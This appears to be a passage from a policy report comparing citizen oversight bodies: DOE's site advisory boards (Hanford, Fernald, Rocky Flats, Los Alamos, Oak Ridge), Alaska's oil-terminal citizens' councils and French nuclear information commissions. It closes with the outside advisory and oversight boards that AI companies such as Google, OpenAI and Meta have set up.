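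Ecology objected to the new board and to how DOE had created it. It called the change the result of several years of "unilateral decide-announce-defend decision-making" and urged DOE to reconsider. Ecology had its own influence to protect, because the change reduced its role in supporting the board and recruiting members. But its complaint is hard to dismiss, because DOE ended a three-party arrangement after failing to get the other two parties to agree.

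Susan Leckband, who helped lead the board for nearly two decades, thought DOE had been weakening it for years by leaving seats unfilled. There is no direct evidence that DOE delayed appointments for that purpose, and it was also slow to approve members at Savannah River, which suggests a wider backlog. DOE did not cite any particular advice as its reason for replacing the Hanford board in 2026. At Los Alamos in 1997, by contrast, it dropped members after a long dispute over what the board could discuss, though the practical result for the old members was similar.

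It is too early to say whether DOE has captured the new board. It could, because it now chooses all the members and is the only agency they advise. Evidence of the members' independence will come from whether they raise subjects DOE would rather avoid and how DOE responds when they apply for another term.

### After October 1

DOE does not appear to have published the names of the new members. In late November, the latest news about the Hanford board on DOE's *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards* page was still the August announcement. The page listed a November 10 virtual meeting between the head of the cleanup program and the chairs of the local boards, but no Hanford appointments. DOE may have appointed members without announcing it there, in which case their neighbors have no easy way to find out who is supposed to represent them.

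There was also no sign by then that Washington State or the tribes had created a board of their own. In August, King said the state had not decided whether to contest DOE's decision. Ecology can still enforce the Tri-Party Agreement and consult the public, but it would need another way to hear from tribes, unions and environmental groups together.

The existing Oregon Hanford Cleanup Board is closer to a substitute. Its 20 members include ten citizens, six state legislators and a representative of the Umatilla, and it advises both DOE and the regulators. The Oregon Department of Energy's *Oregon Hanford Cleanup Board Reflects on 2023 Activities* describes its work. DOE cannot dissolve the board or choose its members. But the board mainly represents Oregon, which did not sign the Tri-Party Agreement, and it has no seats for Hanford's unions or the cities next to the site.

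## Prince William Sound: a citizens' council that watches private companies

Since 1989, the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC) has monitored the marine terminal at Valdez, on Alaska's south coast, where the Trans-Alaska Pipeline ends, and the tankers that load there. Most of its funding comes from Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, the private company that runs the pipeline and terminal for Harvest Alaska, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil. Alyeska pays the council about $4.37 million a year, according to PWSRCAC's *Year in Review*. That is more than DOE spends on all eight of its local boards combined.

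### From the spill to a contract

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto Bligh Reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Some of the oil reached communities 200 miles away. Many people thought the companies and the officials who monitored them had grown complacent.

A citizens' committee formed that year and reviewed the spill plan that Alyeska released in August. By the committee's account, its comments went into major revisions that Alyeska made that December. In early 1990 the group, then known as RCAC, said it would incorporate as a nonprofit and sign a contract obliging Alyeska to fund it. It also wanted a "formal and verifiable process" to make sure the company took its advice seriously.

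The council and Alyeska signed their contract on February 8, 1990. According to PWSRCAC's *Contract between the Council and Alyeska*, it guarantees the council independence, access to Alyeska's facilities and yearly funding. Alyeska has no right to "any degree of control over the formation or operation" of the council, a protection that DOE's boards lack.

### What the Oil Pollution Act adds

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act that August. It modeled the Act's section on citizen oversight after Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in Shetland where industry, government and local people already worked together. The Act created two pilot programs, one for Prince William Sound and one for Cook Inlet, the bay southwest of Anchorage.

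Under the Act, fishing, fish-farming, Native, environmental, recreation and tourism groups each nominate people for a seat on the council, and the governor chooses from the nominees. Seven local governments pick their own members. The council elects its chair, hires its staff and may do its own research. Federal agencies must consult it before they act on the terminal's permits. Its advice goes to a four-member association of industry and government representatives, which has five days to explain any rejection in writing.

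The Act let Alyeska meet these requirements in Prince William Sound by funding the existing citizens' council instead, under a contract that lasts as long as the pipeline operates. The government must certify each year that the council serves the Act's goals and broadly represents the region. The contract therefore replaces the Act's rules on consultation and five-day replies. The Act includes no right of entry, so the council's access to the terminal also comes from the contract.

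The funding is harder for Alyeska to escape. If it stopped paying, it would lose the exemption, and the Act's main rules would apply. Under those rules, approval of the spill plans for the terminal and its tankers is effective only while the companies fund a council, and they need approved plans to ship oil. A company trying to get rid of its critics would therefore have to pay for a new council whose members it had not chosen.

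The Act set the council's funding at up to $2 million a year, adjusted for inflation in Anchorage, and let the two sides agree on changes. They renegotiate the amount every three years. Prices have more than doubled since 1990, so today's payment is probably worth no more in real terms than the first one.

The Act limits the councils to giving advice and bars any council it creates from suing, except to enforce a contract. That exception could be valuable to the Prince William Sound council, because its access and funding are both contract terms.

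### Members, staff and the yearly certificate

Nineteen organizations hold the council's 20 seats, including nine cities and boroughs, several Native corporations and village councils, a fishermen's group, a coalition of seven environmental groups and the state chamber of commerce. Valdez has two seats, and each organization chooses its own representatives. In March, PWSRCAC (2026) told the mayor of Whittier in a letter that the term of the town's representative, who had served since 2015, was about to end. All 20 seats were filled in June 2025, while many seats at Hanford, where DOE had to approve members, were empty that October.

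The council has 17 staff, including seven project managers, and five volunteer committees that include technical experts. Every morning Alyeska sends the staff its tanker schedule and a list of available response vessels. Managers from the two organizations meet monthly. The council also hires outside scientists and engineers, and PWSRCAC's *2025 Recertification Evaluation* (2025) lists more than 30 reports from roughly the previous three years.

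That document is the council's application to the Coast Guard, which handles the yearly certification on the president's behalf. Since 2002, the Coast Guard has required a full application only every third year, and it asks for public comment only in those years. In 2023 it received 76 comments on the council, all supportive. The latest certificate arrived in late June 2026, about three months later than usual because of a government shutdown, and expires in February 2027, according to PWSRCAC's *Council recertified by U.S. Coast Guard*.

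The Coast Guard is awkwardly placed to judge the council, because it helps regulate the tankers and the council sometimes criticizes it. Its application form also includes a question about how far the council is building "cooperation rather than confrontation" with industry and government. An unfriendly official could use that question against a council that objected too often. There is no sign that this has happened, and the council has been the certified group since 1991.

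### The liners under the tank farm

The council's longest-running dispute with Alyeska concerns the lined basins around the terminal's 14 crude-oil storage tanks. The basins are meant to hold leaked oil before it reaches groundwater and then the port. Their asphalt lining is nearly 50 years old and buried under several feet of gravel. When workers have removed gravel to inspect it, they have found holes or cracks about 20 percent of the time.

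The state also gives Alyeska a 60 percent "prevention credit" for the lining, which lets the company plan for far fewer responders and less equipment in a spill. If the basins leak, Alyeska has received that credit for protection the lining does not provide.

In 2019 the council asked the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation, the main regulator for the liners, to make sure they would hold. Alyeska said that removing the gravel would be expensive and could do more harm, so the council hired an engineer, Craig Benson, to find a way to test the liners without digging them up. Benson's report, released in January 2023, showed how surveyors could find holes by applying a voltage and looking for places where current leaked through. He concluded that they would have to test at least a fifth of the lining to be confident in the result.

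Alyeska tried electrical testing in July 2024, and the council paid Benson and another engineer to review the trial. In February 2025 the state gave Alyeska until July 2026 to begin inspections and until November 2028 to finish them. In August 2025 Alyeska proposed flooding the basins with water instead. In November the council was still preparing its comments on the change.

Flooding may be a good test, since it shows directly whether a basin holds liquid. The council's money was still useful, because it paid for a practical alternative to digging and for experts who could check Alyeska's trial. But only the regulator could set a deadline, and its deadline is nine years after the council's 2019 request.

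### The broken vents

The other dispute began in early 2022, when uncleared snow and ice damaged the vents on several crude-oil tanks and sheared some off. Oil vapor escaped near Valdez, and members of the public raised concerns. The council hired a consultant, Ranajit Sahu, who estimated that 79 to 193 tons of organic compounds and hazardous pollutants had escaped in February and March.

The study's estimate covers a wide range, and PWSRCAC calls it preliminary. Alyeska disagrees with the study but, according to the council, has not said which parts it considers wrong. Without an explanation, residents can't tell whether the company has found an error or just dislikes the result.

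After current and former Alyeska employees brought it safety concerns, including some about the vents, the council commissioned a broader report from Billie Garde, a Washington lawyer. In 2023 Garde reported unacceptable safety risks at the terminal. Alyeska took this report more seriously. It conducted internal reviews, hired an outside auditor, and began to improve its training and examine overdue maintenance. The council credits the company with substantial work but still hears from worried employees.

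The report also brought workers' complaints to officials in Washington with far more power than the citizens' council. Alaska's senators, Lisa Murkowski and Dan Sullivan, asked GAO to examine the Joint Pipeline Office, a group of federal and state agencies that oversees the pipeline and terminal. In June 2025 GAO recommended that the agencies clarify their roles. The council was disappointed that GAO told the agencies to review their own work instead of finding the gaps in oversight itself.

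The council's access to information has limits. After a fire near one of the large tanks in August 2023, the council asked both Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report, but it had not received a copy by November 2025.

### Rival studies and a joint one

The council and Alyeska had argued about vapor before. Tankers at Valdez used to release it as they filled with oil. In the early 1990s, each side sponsored its own research on how much the terminal added to the town's airborne benzene, which can cause cancer. The studies did not settle the matter. A 1995 federal rule required controls, and Alyeska began capturing the vapor in 1998.

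In a 1999 paper on the Sound's oil trade, the policy scholar George Busenberg called this kind of work adversarial analysis. Each side pays for its own experts and has reason to suspect the other's. Busenberg contrasted it with collaborative analysis, in which the opponents oversee one study together.

The council and the shipping companies disagreed about what kind of tugs should escort loaded tankers. In 1995 they formed a steering committee with the Coast Guard and the state regulator, and hired one research team to assess the risks of tanker traffic. Committee members could question the team's assumptions during the work, and local mariners contributed their knowledge of the route. After the team finished in 1996, the shippers stationed an ocean-going rescue tug near the entrance to the Sound. More powerful and maneuverable escort tugs arrived in 1999.

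The two sides worked on the assessment together, but a National Research Council panel later criticized parts of its method, including its reliance on expert judgment. Major tanker accidents are so rare, however, that any estimate of their likelihood depends partly on judgment. Because both sides had helped examine the assumptions, neither could easily dismiss them. The citizens' review at Rocky Flats gained some of the same benefit from the way it chose its reviewers.

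But a joint study requires both sides to agree. If the council had waited for Alyeska's agreement before estimating the 2022 vapor release, there might have been no public estimate. The council's ability to pay for a study alone also gives Alyeska a reason to cooperate, since the study can go ahead without it.

### What changed on the water

Two escort vessels now accompany each loaded tanker through the Sound. The 1990 Act required this only for tankers with single hulls, which the industry was due to phase out. The council campaigned to keep both escorts for the safer double-hulled ships that replaced them, and Congress extended the requirement in 2010. This is one of the better examples of the council's influence, because the old rule would otherwise have lapsed as the fleet changed.

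Much of the rest came directly from Congress. The Act required a navigation light at Bligh Reef, wider electronic tracking of tankers, stores of cleanup equipment around the Sound and at least two practice exercises a year. Alyeska has about 350 vessels under contract to help with a spill, many of them fishing boats. The council watches their training and reports on the drills.

Some of the council's work is less dramatic, such as lobbying for repairs to a weather buoy. Loaded tankers may not leave through Hinchinbrook Entrance, the passage to the open ocean, when winds exceed 45 knots or seas exceed 15 feet. The Coast Guard relies mainly on this one buoy to judge those conditions, and it worked only briefly between December 2023 and June 2025. The council pushed for repairs and helped draft a state resolution, and the buoy returned to service. The agency that owns the buoy might have fixed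 it anyway, but the council had kept legislators aware of the problem.

No tanker has had a comparable spill in the Sound since 1989. In the year to June 2025, Alyeska reported seven spills totaling just over 7.5 gallons of various substances. A larger spill from the terminal in April 2020 put about 1,400 gallons of oil into Port Valdez. The record is good, but nobody can say how many accidents the council itself prevented, because double hulls, escorts and stricter rules were all introduced in the same period and less oil now moves through the port.

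### Cook Inlet

The same Act created the Cook Inlet council, which has a milder reputation. Who appoints the members does not easily explain the difference. Under the Act, Homer, Seldovia, Kodiak and two boroughs choose members for the Cook Inlet council, and all five also have seats on the Prince William Sound council.

Money may explain more. The Act originally capped industry's payment for Cook Inlet at $1 million a year, half the limit for Prince William Sound. Congress replaced that cap in 2014 with a minimum of $1.4 million. The Cook Inlet council has to cover offshore facilities as well as terminals and tankers on its smaller budget, so it can less easily afford a long technical argument like the one the Prince William Sound council has kept up over the liners.

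The councils also began differently. The Prince William Sound group formed in the year of the spill and had its contract before Congress acted. Many of its members' communities fished the waters the oil had reached, so they had a strong reason to press the company and did not depend on it for their living. Cook Inlet's council had no disaster of that size at its own terminals to unite its members. It may also have had less to object to, so its less confrontational record does not prove that the industry captured it.

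The Coast Guard has continued to certify the Cook Inlet council. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Recertification of Cook Inlet Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* (2025) covers the year to August 2026 and reports no substantive changes since the last full application.

Congress hoped other major oil terminals would eventually have similar programs. Steiner (1994), of the University of Alaska Fairbanks, called the Alaskan pilot an "unequivocal success" and proposed citizens' councils for at-risk waters across the country. In August 2026, Lewis was still arguing for a council on the Gulf Coast in *The Potential Benefits of a Regional Citizens’ Advisory Council* (2026).

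### Money, scope and the new pipeline leases

Alyeska can't choose the council's members, but the contract lets it audit the council, which may spend Alyeska's payments only on agreed subjects. Under a 2010 settlement over an audit, the council's managers must check its compliance every year and report to the board, according to PWSRCAC's *Alyeska Contract Compliance Verification Report Approval* (2022). A company should be able to check that a group it funds spends the money as agreed, but the audit right also gives Alyeska a way to challenge work it dislikes. The audits have not stopped the council from publishing reports that the company rejects.

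Limits on scope are a bigger problem for environmental groups. In August 2026 the federal Bureau of Land Management began reviewing a plan to let the pipeline operate for another 30 years, although its current permit runs until 2034. Cooper Freeman of the Center for Biological Diversity objected that burning the pipeline's oil was damaging Alaska's climate. The council can't take up that argument in its oversight work. David Janka, who represents the town of Cordova on the council, told local officials that the council could comment only on the terminal and the tankers (*Some Cordovans express concern over 30-year Alaska Pipeline renewal*, The Cordova Times, 2026).

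The council also had little time to comment. The bureau first allowed 15 days, and the council asked for 30. Officials extended the period by a week, which Janka called "disappointing but better."

Alaska renewed the pipeline's lease on state land on December 2, adding at least 22 years to the old term. Some people had warned that the state would lose leverage by renewing so early, but officials replied that their power to inspect did not depend on the lease's end date. Officials also declined to require a new oversight role for Alaska Native people, according to Alaska News' *Alaska renews trans-Alaska pipeline's state land lease for 30 years* (2026). The federal review was still open.

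The renewals should also prolong the council's life, because its contract lasts as long as the pipeline operates. Its work may grow too, since the pipeline carries about 460,000 barrels a day and state forecasters expect about 650,000 within a few years. But Alyeska planned to cut 60 jobs, or 8 percent of its workforce, by January 2026. Citing a lack of staff, it had already postponed a program to reduce human error that it had planned in response to Garde's report. The council fears that the complacency of 1989 is returning.

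### France's right to information

French law gives citizens' commissions at nuclear plants a right to information that the Prince William Sound council has only through its contract. The government began encouraging these local information commissions in 1981, and a 2006 law on nuclear transparency required them at major sites. Their members include local elected officials, environmental groups, unions and technical experts.

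A plant's operator must give the commission the documents it needs for its work, except for legally protected information such as security secrets, and must promptly report incidents to it. The regulator has a similar duty to share information. A commission may order its own expert studies and have samples taken around the plant. A 2015 law required at least one public meeting a year and let commissions ask to visit the facilities.

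Commissions use these rights to question operators about incidents and planned changes, and some send observers along on the regulator's inspections. At Fessenheim, a plant near the German border that closed in 2020, the commission hired independent scientists to examine the major safety review that the reactors underwent every ten years. French commissions can't shut down a reactor, and their money comes mainly from national and local government. Many have small budgets, so they may not be able to pay experts to analyze the documents they receive.

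## What separated the strong boards from the weak ones

The boards at Fernald and Los Alamos both advised the Department of Energy (DOE) under the same federal charter. The Fernald board helped settle the plan for its whole site, while DOE replaced many of the Los Alamos board's members after a dispute over what the board could discuss. The formal rules explain little of that difference. The stronger bodies had good information and members with a range of opinions, but they also had some way to impose consequences on an operator that ignored them.

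| Body | Who sat on it | What members could find out | Clearest change it helped bring about | What happened when it became inconvenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernald | Neighbors, activists, officials and union leaders picked by an outsider | DOE's data, with the board's own consultant to explain it | Limits on land use that became binding | Little conflict with DOE over its main advice |
| Rocky Flats | Neighbors, plant workers, academics, officials and peace activists | A new calculation by scientists the citizens chose | A plutonium limit of 50 picocuries per gram instead of 651 | DOE narrowed the citizens' review but paid for it |
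| Los Alamos, after 1997 | People DOE chose, about half with ties to the laboratory or DOE money | What DOE and the laboratory released | None clear by the end of 1998 | DOE had already replaced members of the earlier board |
| Hanford, until 2026 | Mostly nominees of tribes, unions, cities and other organizations | DOE's briefings and the views of two active regulators | An outside review of a contractor's overhead costs | DOE left seats unfilled, then replaced the board |
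| Prince William Sound | Representatives of cities, Native groups and other local organizations | Its own studies, and access to the terminal by contract | Two escorts kept for double-hulled tankers | Alyeska disputed its studies but could not remove its members |

The strong boards had sources of leverage that the Los Alamos board lacked. Fernald's neighbors had already won in court, and DOE did not want another lawsuit from them. At Rocky Flats, the citizens had a credible plutonium figure far below the agencies' own. Hanford's regulators could use the board's advice when negotiating binding deadlines. Alyeska can't stop funding the board that criticizes it without bringing stricter federal rules on itself.

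Timing probably mattered too, as Fernald's early advice on land use suggests. Fernald and Rocky Flats had also stopped making weapons materials, so their boards avoided the argument over new weapons work that divided Los Alamos. But the five bodies differed in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much each advantage contributed.

### What DOE's researchers looked for

DOE tried several times to find out why its boards performed so differently. In 1995 a steering committee of board members and DOE officials agreed on six goals for the boards. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a DOE lab, then surveyed board members, DOE liaisons and regulators at 12 sites in 1996 and 1997. Performance varied widely between boards and changed significantly over time. People at Oak Ridge, for example, complained about how DOE responded to their advice. But the questionnaire could not show why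 some boards did better than others.

DOE therefore had the laboratory study nine boards more closely in 1998. Bradbury and Branch spent three to five days at each site, where they watched meetings, read the boards' records and interviewed members, former members, officials and regulators for about an hour each. They judged the boards by the quality of discussion among the members, with the public, and with DOE and the regulators. Six factors seemed to affect it:

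- the community, including how much residents cared about the site and whether it still did weapons work;
- the mix of people on the board;
- whether members agreed on the board's purpose and were committed to seeking consensus;
- how well the board ran its agenda, meetings and staff;
- its contact with the wider public;
- how seriously DOE and the regulators took it.

A board can't do much about a lack of local interest. At Paducah, a uranium plant in Kentucky, the cleanup attracted so little interest that the board had trouble finding and keeping members. Meetings are easier to fix, and Bradbury and Branch thought a neutral facilitator often helped. They found that boards did better when members wanted DOE's critics included and looked for points everyone could agree on.

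Scheduling problems unfortunately kept the researchers from visiting Fernald, the board with perhaps the best reputation. They also chose not to examine how many recommendations each board made or what DOE did with them. They reasoned that DOE had created the boards to get advice that reflected the whole community, so they studied the conditions that produce such advice. A board could therefore do well by their standard even if its advice never changed a decision.

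Members' satisfaction can also be a poor guide to influence. At Savannah River in 1998, members liked how DOE treated them. Its staff had to answer recommendations within ten days, and a list of each one's status hung by the responsible manager's office. At Rocky Flats, several members found DOE's replies so perfunctory that they wondered whether their work was worthwhile, and some had withdrawn. Yet citizens at Rocky Flats later got the agencies to abandon a cleanup level they had already adopted.

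In the first half of 2002 the laboratory's researchers visited seven sites, this time including Fernald. Bradbury and colleagues asked people whether DOE disclosed information openly, dealt with the issues they cared about, made decisions in a way they could follow and influence, treated them with respect, and could be held to its promises. They argued that an agency had to do all five, because a weakness in one would undermine the others. At every site the board had become the center of public involvement. Because DOE's staff changed often, board members sometimes remembered best what the department had promised.

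The researchers also made their visits as DOE was cutting back on local consultation. By the late 1990s, most boards expected to comment on important reports before DOE released them. In 2002, headquarters barred the sites from consulting local people while drafting plans for a faster cleanup. This alarmed many board members, and some warned that people who lost their say in the process would look for ways to oppose DOE from outside. Savannah River was an exception, but the researchers had visited it before most of these changes.

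DOE paid for all this research, and the public participation coordinators at the seven sites reviewed the 2003 report. The researchers still criticized DOE, as their account of Los Alamos shows. A bigger weakness is that they relied heavily on interviews with people who had put years of work into the boards.

Researchers at another DOE laboratory had run into the same difficulty when they tried to define success. Carnes, Schweitzer and colleagues (1996), in *Performance Measures for Evaluating Public Participation Activities*, drew on about 146 interviews and 106 written surveys from nine sites. One of their seven measures was whether public participation had improved important decisions, which they proposed to assess by asking participants to rate its effect on a five-point scale. This is easy and better than nothing, but participants cannot observe the decision DOE would have made without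 a board.

### What a count of accepted advice can show

When Weeks studied the boards around 2000, DOE kept no overall record of what became of their recommendations, but it later published totals. *DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board* (Alexander, Freeman and Cantrell, 2013) reports 1,438 recommendations since 1994, of which DOE had accepted 74 percent in full and 16 percent in part. *U.S. DOE's Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board* (Borak, Gilliland and colleagues, 2015) gives a total of more than 1,544, with 72 percent accepted in full and 16 percent in part.

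The small drop may hide a larger one among the newer recommendations. The two sets of figures imply that DOE fully accepted somewhat under half of the roughly 100 recommendations added between the two papers. Because the percentages are rounded, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to three-fifths, and DOE may not yet have answered some of the newest ones. Savannah River's board did well over a later period. According to the Exchange Monitor's *Savannah River Advisory Board Has Strong Track Record With DOE*, DOE fully or partly approved 15 of the 20 recommendations the board made in 2016 and 2017, and three were still pending.

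These totals are good evidence that DOE usually answered its boards and seldom rejected their recommendations outright. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because a request for clearer fact sheets counts as much as advice on a billion-dollar cleanup, and DOE itself reports whether it has accepted a recommendation. Members of some boards had also complained to Weeks that DOE accepted recommendations without acting on them.

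DOE can also affect the rate through the questions it asks. Each year the staff of the local boards report on what the boards contributed. Alexander and colleagues explain that this helps managers decide whether to change their requests so that the boards focus on subjects where DOE wants advice. That is a sensible way to avoid wasting volunteers' time, but a board that mostly answers DOE's questions will probably give more advice that DOE can accept. Both papers acknowledge that numbers can't fully measure how effective the boards are. Alexander and colleagues also report that members doubted DOE took their advice as often as it should.

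### Four ways to choose members

Bradbury and Branch found four methods of choosing members in 1998. Most boards picked their own, an independent panel picked Oak Ridge's, organizations named most of Hanford's, and DOE picked those at Los Alamos. DOE had the final say everywhere, but who drew up the names mattered a great deal.

Savannah River, a former plutonium and tritium production site in South Carolina, had one of the most careful systems for choosing members. Sixteen citizens spent a year writing the board's charter and selection rules, and held 11 public meetings during that time. A panel of seven members of the public chose the first board. After that, the 25 board members elected new ones. Candidates introduced themselves at a meeting, and those who lost went on a waiting list for two years. The rules set aside places for groups such as business, labor and environmentalists, and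 balanced the board by race, sex and place of residence.

The resulting board resembled the region in most respects except its opinions about nuclear work. Five members held environmental views, but none had close links to an environmental organization or a group opposed to nuclear activities. The main person with such links had resigned early on. Most members seemed to support DOE's mission at the site. Letting a board elect its own members can keep the operator from packing it, but members may still prefer people who think as they do, even when they follow fair rules.

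At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which has a weapons plant and a national laboratory, board members did not help choose their successors. DOE invited applications, and an independent arbitrator appointed a four-person panel with one member each from the city, a committee of local officials, and the environmental community, plus another citizen. The panel listed the qualities the board most needed. The arbitrator then matched applicants to that list without knowing who they were, and the panel interviewed the best matches.

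Even this did not produce a balanced board. In late 1998, nine of the 14 members worked or had worked for companies involved in DOE's activities. Three members with environmental, health or peace-activist views had resigned early that year, after months of personal attacks and deadlock. The board had no facilitator to calm things down and seldom hired outside experts, which the three gave as one of their reasons for leaving. The remaining members switched from consensus to majority votes. Several said they were relieved that meetings were less contentious.

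DOE itself then looked for new critics. It made a priority of replacing the three who had left and recruiting someone from Scarboro, a mostly Black neighborhood half a mile from the weapons plant. EPA supported the effort, but some board members objected. Critics who join a board through an independent selection process may still leave if the other members treat them badly.

When a seat belongs to an organization, the organization can replace a member who quits or falls out of favor. The member can also use the organization's existing channels to report back to a wider public. One Savannah River member, by contrast, asked Bradbury and Branch how anyone could tell which public to speak for. However, giving seats to organizations may leave people who belong to none unheard. It also protects a board's independence only if the operator has to accept the nominees, as Alyeska does and DOE did not.

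When the operator chooses the members, as at Los Alamos in 1997, the public has to trust that they are independent. DOE might choose well, and at Oak Ridge it tried to bring critics back, but a later manager can easily reverse that policy.

### The Army's boards

FACA gave DOE a great deal of control over its boards, but it also gave the boards the right to speak as a group. FACA did not cover the Army's boards, so their members could advise the Army only as individuals.

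*Comparison of DOE and Army Advisory Boards* (Branch and Bradbury, 2006) compared DOE's boards with seven of the Army's. A 2005 draft of the study, which Tuler sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Comment on FR Doc # 2019-24923* (2019), describes the differences in detail. Members of six of the seven Army boards agreed that they had very little effect on the Army's decisions. Members of one board had to share a single copy of a technical document. An Army official and a citizen co-chaired each board, but the Army official clearly led, and senior commanders did not attend the meetings the researchers observed.

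Members' inability to send the Army a joint recommendation did particular harm, because it gave them less reason to settle their differences. Their individual comments went into the minutes, if anywhere, and the Army did not have to answer them formally. By contrast, DOE's boards gave written advice and got written replies, so members could check later whether DOE had done what it promised.

The Army's boards did have closer relations with the regulators, who sat on them as ordinary members, and many people thought this helped hold the Army to account. DOE also had far fewer boards, spent more on them and gave them more staff. Branch and Bradbury had designed their studies of the two agencies separately and cautioned that the comparison could not show what caused the differences. They also worked for a DOE laboratory and were comparing DOE with another department. Still, the point about written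 advice is convincing because it concerns what the rules let each kind of board do.

### How an operator can gain control

Control over appointments is the most direct route to capture. DOE used it at Los Alamos and again at Hanford in 2026, and the lawsuit over Los Alamos did not stop it. Prince William Sound had the strongest protection, because the operator has no say over who sits on the council. Fernald's protection was weaker, because DOE chose the members, though from a list drawn up by a committee of the board.

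An operator can also leave a board's members in place but limit what they may discuss. This happened at Los Alamos with plutonium pits, and Branch and Bradbury found similar trouble at Paducah, at Sandia in New Mexico, and at Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas. Managers at Idaho and Savannah River, by contrast, tried to address a broad range of local concerns because they knew they needed public support. At Rocky Flats, the citizens got around DOE's limits by changing an assumption in the calculation. The Prince William Sound council is independent, but it can't take up the climate effects of the oil it monitors.

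Access to information is harder to defend, because an operator may withhold a document that the board doesn't know exists. Rocky Flats members heard a false account of a scientist's funding, and the Prince William Sound council waited more than two years for a fire report without receiving it. DOE's boards were in a better position when they got technical documents at the same time as the regulators, as most did by the 1990s. The events of 2002 showed that headquarters could withdraw that access. Independent experts help a board find errors in the documents it has, but they need the operator's data to answer many questions.

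All the DOE boards depended on DOE for money, and several also depended on its contractors for staff. At Oak Ridge, the board's two support staff worked for the public affairs office of the site's main contractor. Savannah River's support staff also came from a contractor, though that board hired its own facilitator and technical reviewer. Nobody showed that these arrangements changed a board's advice, but they made it hard to convince the public that the board was independent. Prince William Sound has the best protection, since federal law makes it costly for Alyeska to stop paying. Tuler, who studies public involvement, points to another model, in which DOE paid into a fund for community groups for several years and an independent nonprofit managed the grants.

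Local jobs can soften a board's advice without the operator doing anything. Savannah River employed about 14,000 people and was one of the largest employers in South Carolina, and Oak Ridge employed about as many. Employees can still be critical. Union members did useful work at Fernald, and workers brought the safety problems at Valdez to the council. Including people from farther away can help. Hanford's board had members from Oregon and Seattle-based groups, who had less to lose if the site cut jobs, and many of the communities on the Prince William Sound council depend on fishing.

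Members with technical training can dominate a board too, usually with good intentions. Many are retired from the site, so they know it well and have time to read the reports. At Savannah River they led the technical committees, and most of the others deferred to them. At Oak Ridge, some nontechnical members felt intimidated or lost interest. The people best able to follow the operator's reasoning have often spent a career working within it, so a board they dominate may stop asking the questions an outsider would ask.

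Boards found practical remedies for this. Fernald's consultant and Nevada's technical assistant turned long documents into material every member could use. Some Savannah River members insisted that the experts explain an issue before the board voted on it. Deciding by consensus also helped on some boards, because technical members had to persuade everyone else. At Oak Ridge, though, people complained that it let a minority block decisions and led to endless discussion.

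The Oak Ridge board had more success when it opened one well-defined problem to people outside the board. It sponsored a working group on the future use of the contaminated land, whose 20 to 30 participants met every other week for a year and a half. Unlike the board, the group had a professional who served as both technical adviser and facilitator. Participants who agreed with the recommendations signed them as individuals, and dissenters could write their own reports. The board endorsed the recommendations, and DOE adopted them into its cleanup program.

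### Better decisions, or consent to decisions already made

Close observers of the boards disagree about what the boards were for. In *Beyond the Usual Suspects*, Applegate argued from experience at Fernald that a citizens' board can improve a decision because its members come to know the whole site. The activist Greg Mello feared the Los Alamos board would lend approval to new waste it was not allowed to question.

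DOE was open about wanting the community's consent. Bradbury and Branch describe the boards' purpose as helping DOE make policies that it could implement "with community consent". In its yearly review, the department also asks whether a board provided community support that helped the site move forward. This is a legitimate interest, since an agency that wants its neighbors' agreement has a reason to change a plan they dislike.

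Rocky Flats is the best evidence for Applegate's side. Citizens challenged a plutonium level the agencies had already adopted, and the agencies changed it, so the citizens can't have just been approving what the agencies wanted. A DOE official there told Bradbury and Branch that the board had made the department re-examine its assumptions and consider issues it would otherwise have missed. But DOE also gained from the final agreement, which let more contamination stay deep in the ground.

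Fernald supports both views. The board produced a coherent plan and persuaded neighbors to accept a waste facility that DOE would have struggled to build over their objections. Tuler attributes the board's success to how its leaders and the agencies ran it, giving members time to learn before they offered advice. Mello's criticism fits Los Alamos much better than Fernald.

The two boards also differed in what would happen if they said no. Fernald's neighbors could have gone back to court, and DOE could not have ignored them. At Los Alamos, DOE could replace members who caused trouble, and a board's approval is much less convincing when the operator has that power.

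## The outside bodies AI companies have now

Frontier AI companies have convened outside advisory groups, given a few outside boards formal power, and surveyed the public about how AI models should behave. In 2026 two companies also began letting outside researchers work in their offices. These researchers see far more than the public does, but no community chose them, and the companies set the terms of their work.

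### Advisory groups

Google announced an external council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. The company had picked all eight members, who were supposed to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

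Google apparently wanted a range of political opinions, much like what FACA requires of federal committees. But nobody outside the company helped choose the members, so people who disliked the choice could only complain to Google. At Los Alamos, by contrast, an independent committee recruited the first board in public.

OpenAI convened a commission in April 2025 to advise on the future of the nonprofit that controls it. The members, who included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta, heard from hundreds of people in community groups. In July they urged OpenAI to fund the nonprofit well and involve communities in its work. That month, OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community organizations.

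OpenAI responded quickly by creating the fund, though it is hard to know whether it would have created something similar anyway. The commission's subject was philanthropy, and it had no continuing job of checking OpenAI's models or whether the company kept its safety promises.

### Boards with formal power

Facebook, now Meta, gave up more control when it created its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in October 2020. The board's charter requires the company to follow its rulings on whether particular posts stay up, unless doing so would break the law. Meta can reject the board's broader policy advice but must respond to it publicly.

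The board used this power in May 2021, when it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but ruled that the penalty could not be open-ended and gave the company six months to reconsider it. In June, Facebook set the suspension at two years. DOE's local boards could never have forced such a decision, but the Oversight Board's binding power covers only individual pieces of content and accounts. Meta still controls the design of its systems.

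Meta funds its Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it decides whether to add more, as it did in 2022. It also chose the first co-chairs, who helped it choose the other founding members. The board makes its rulings independently, but most of its founding members were lawyers, academics, journalists and former officials rather than ordinary citizens.

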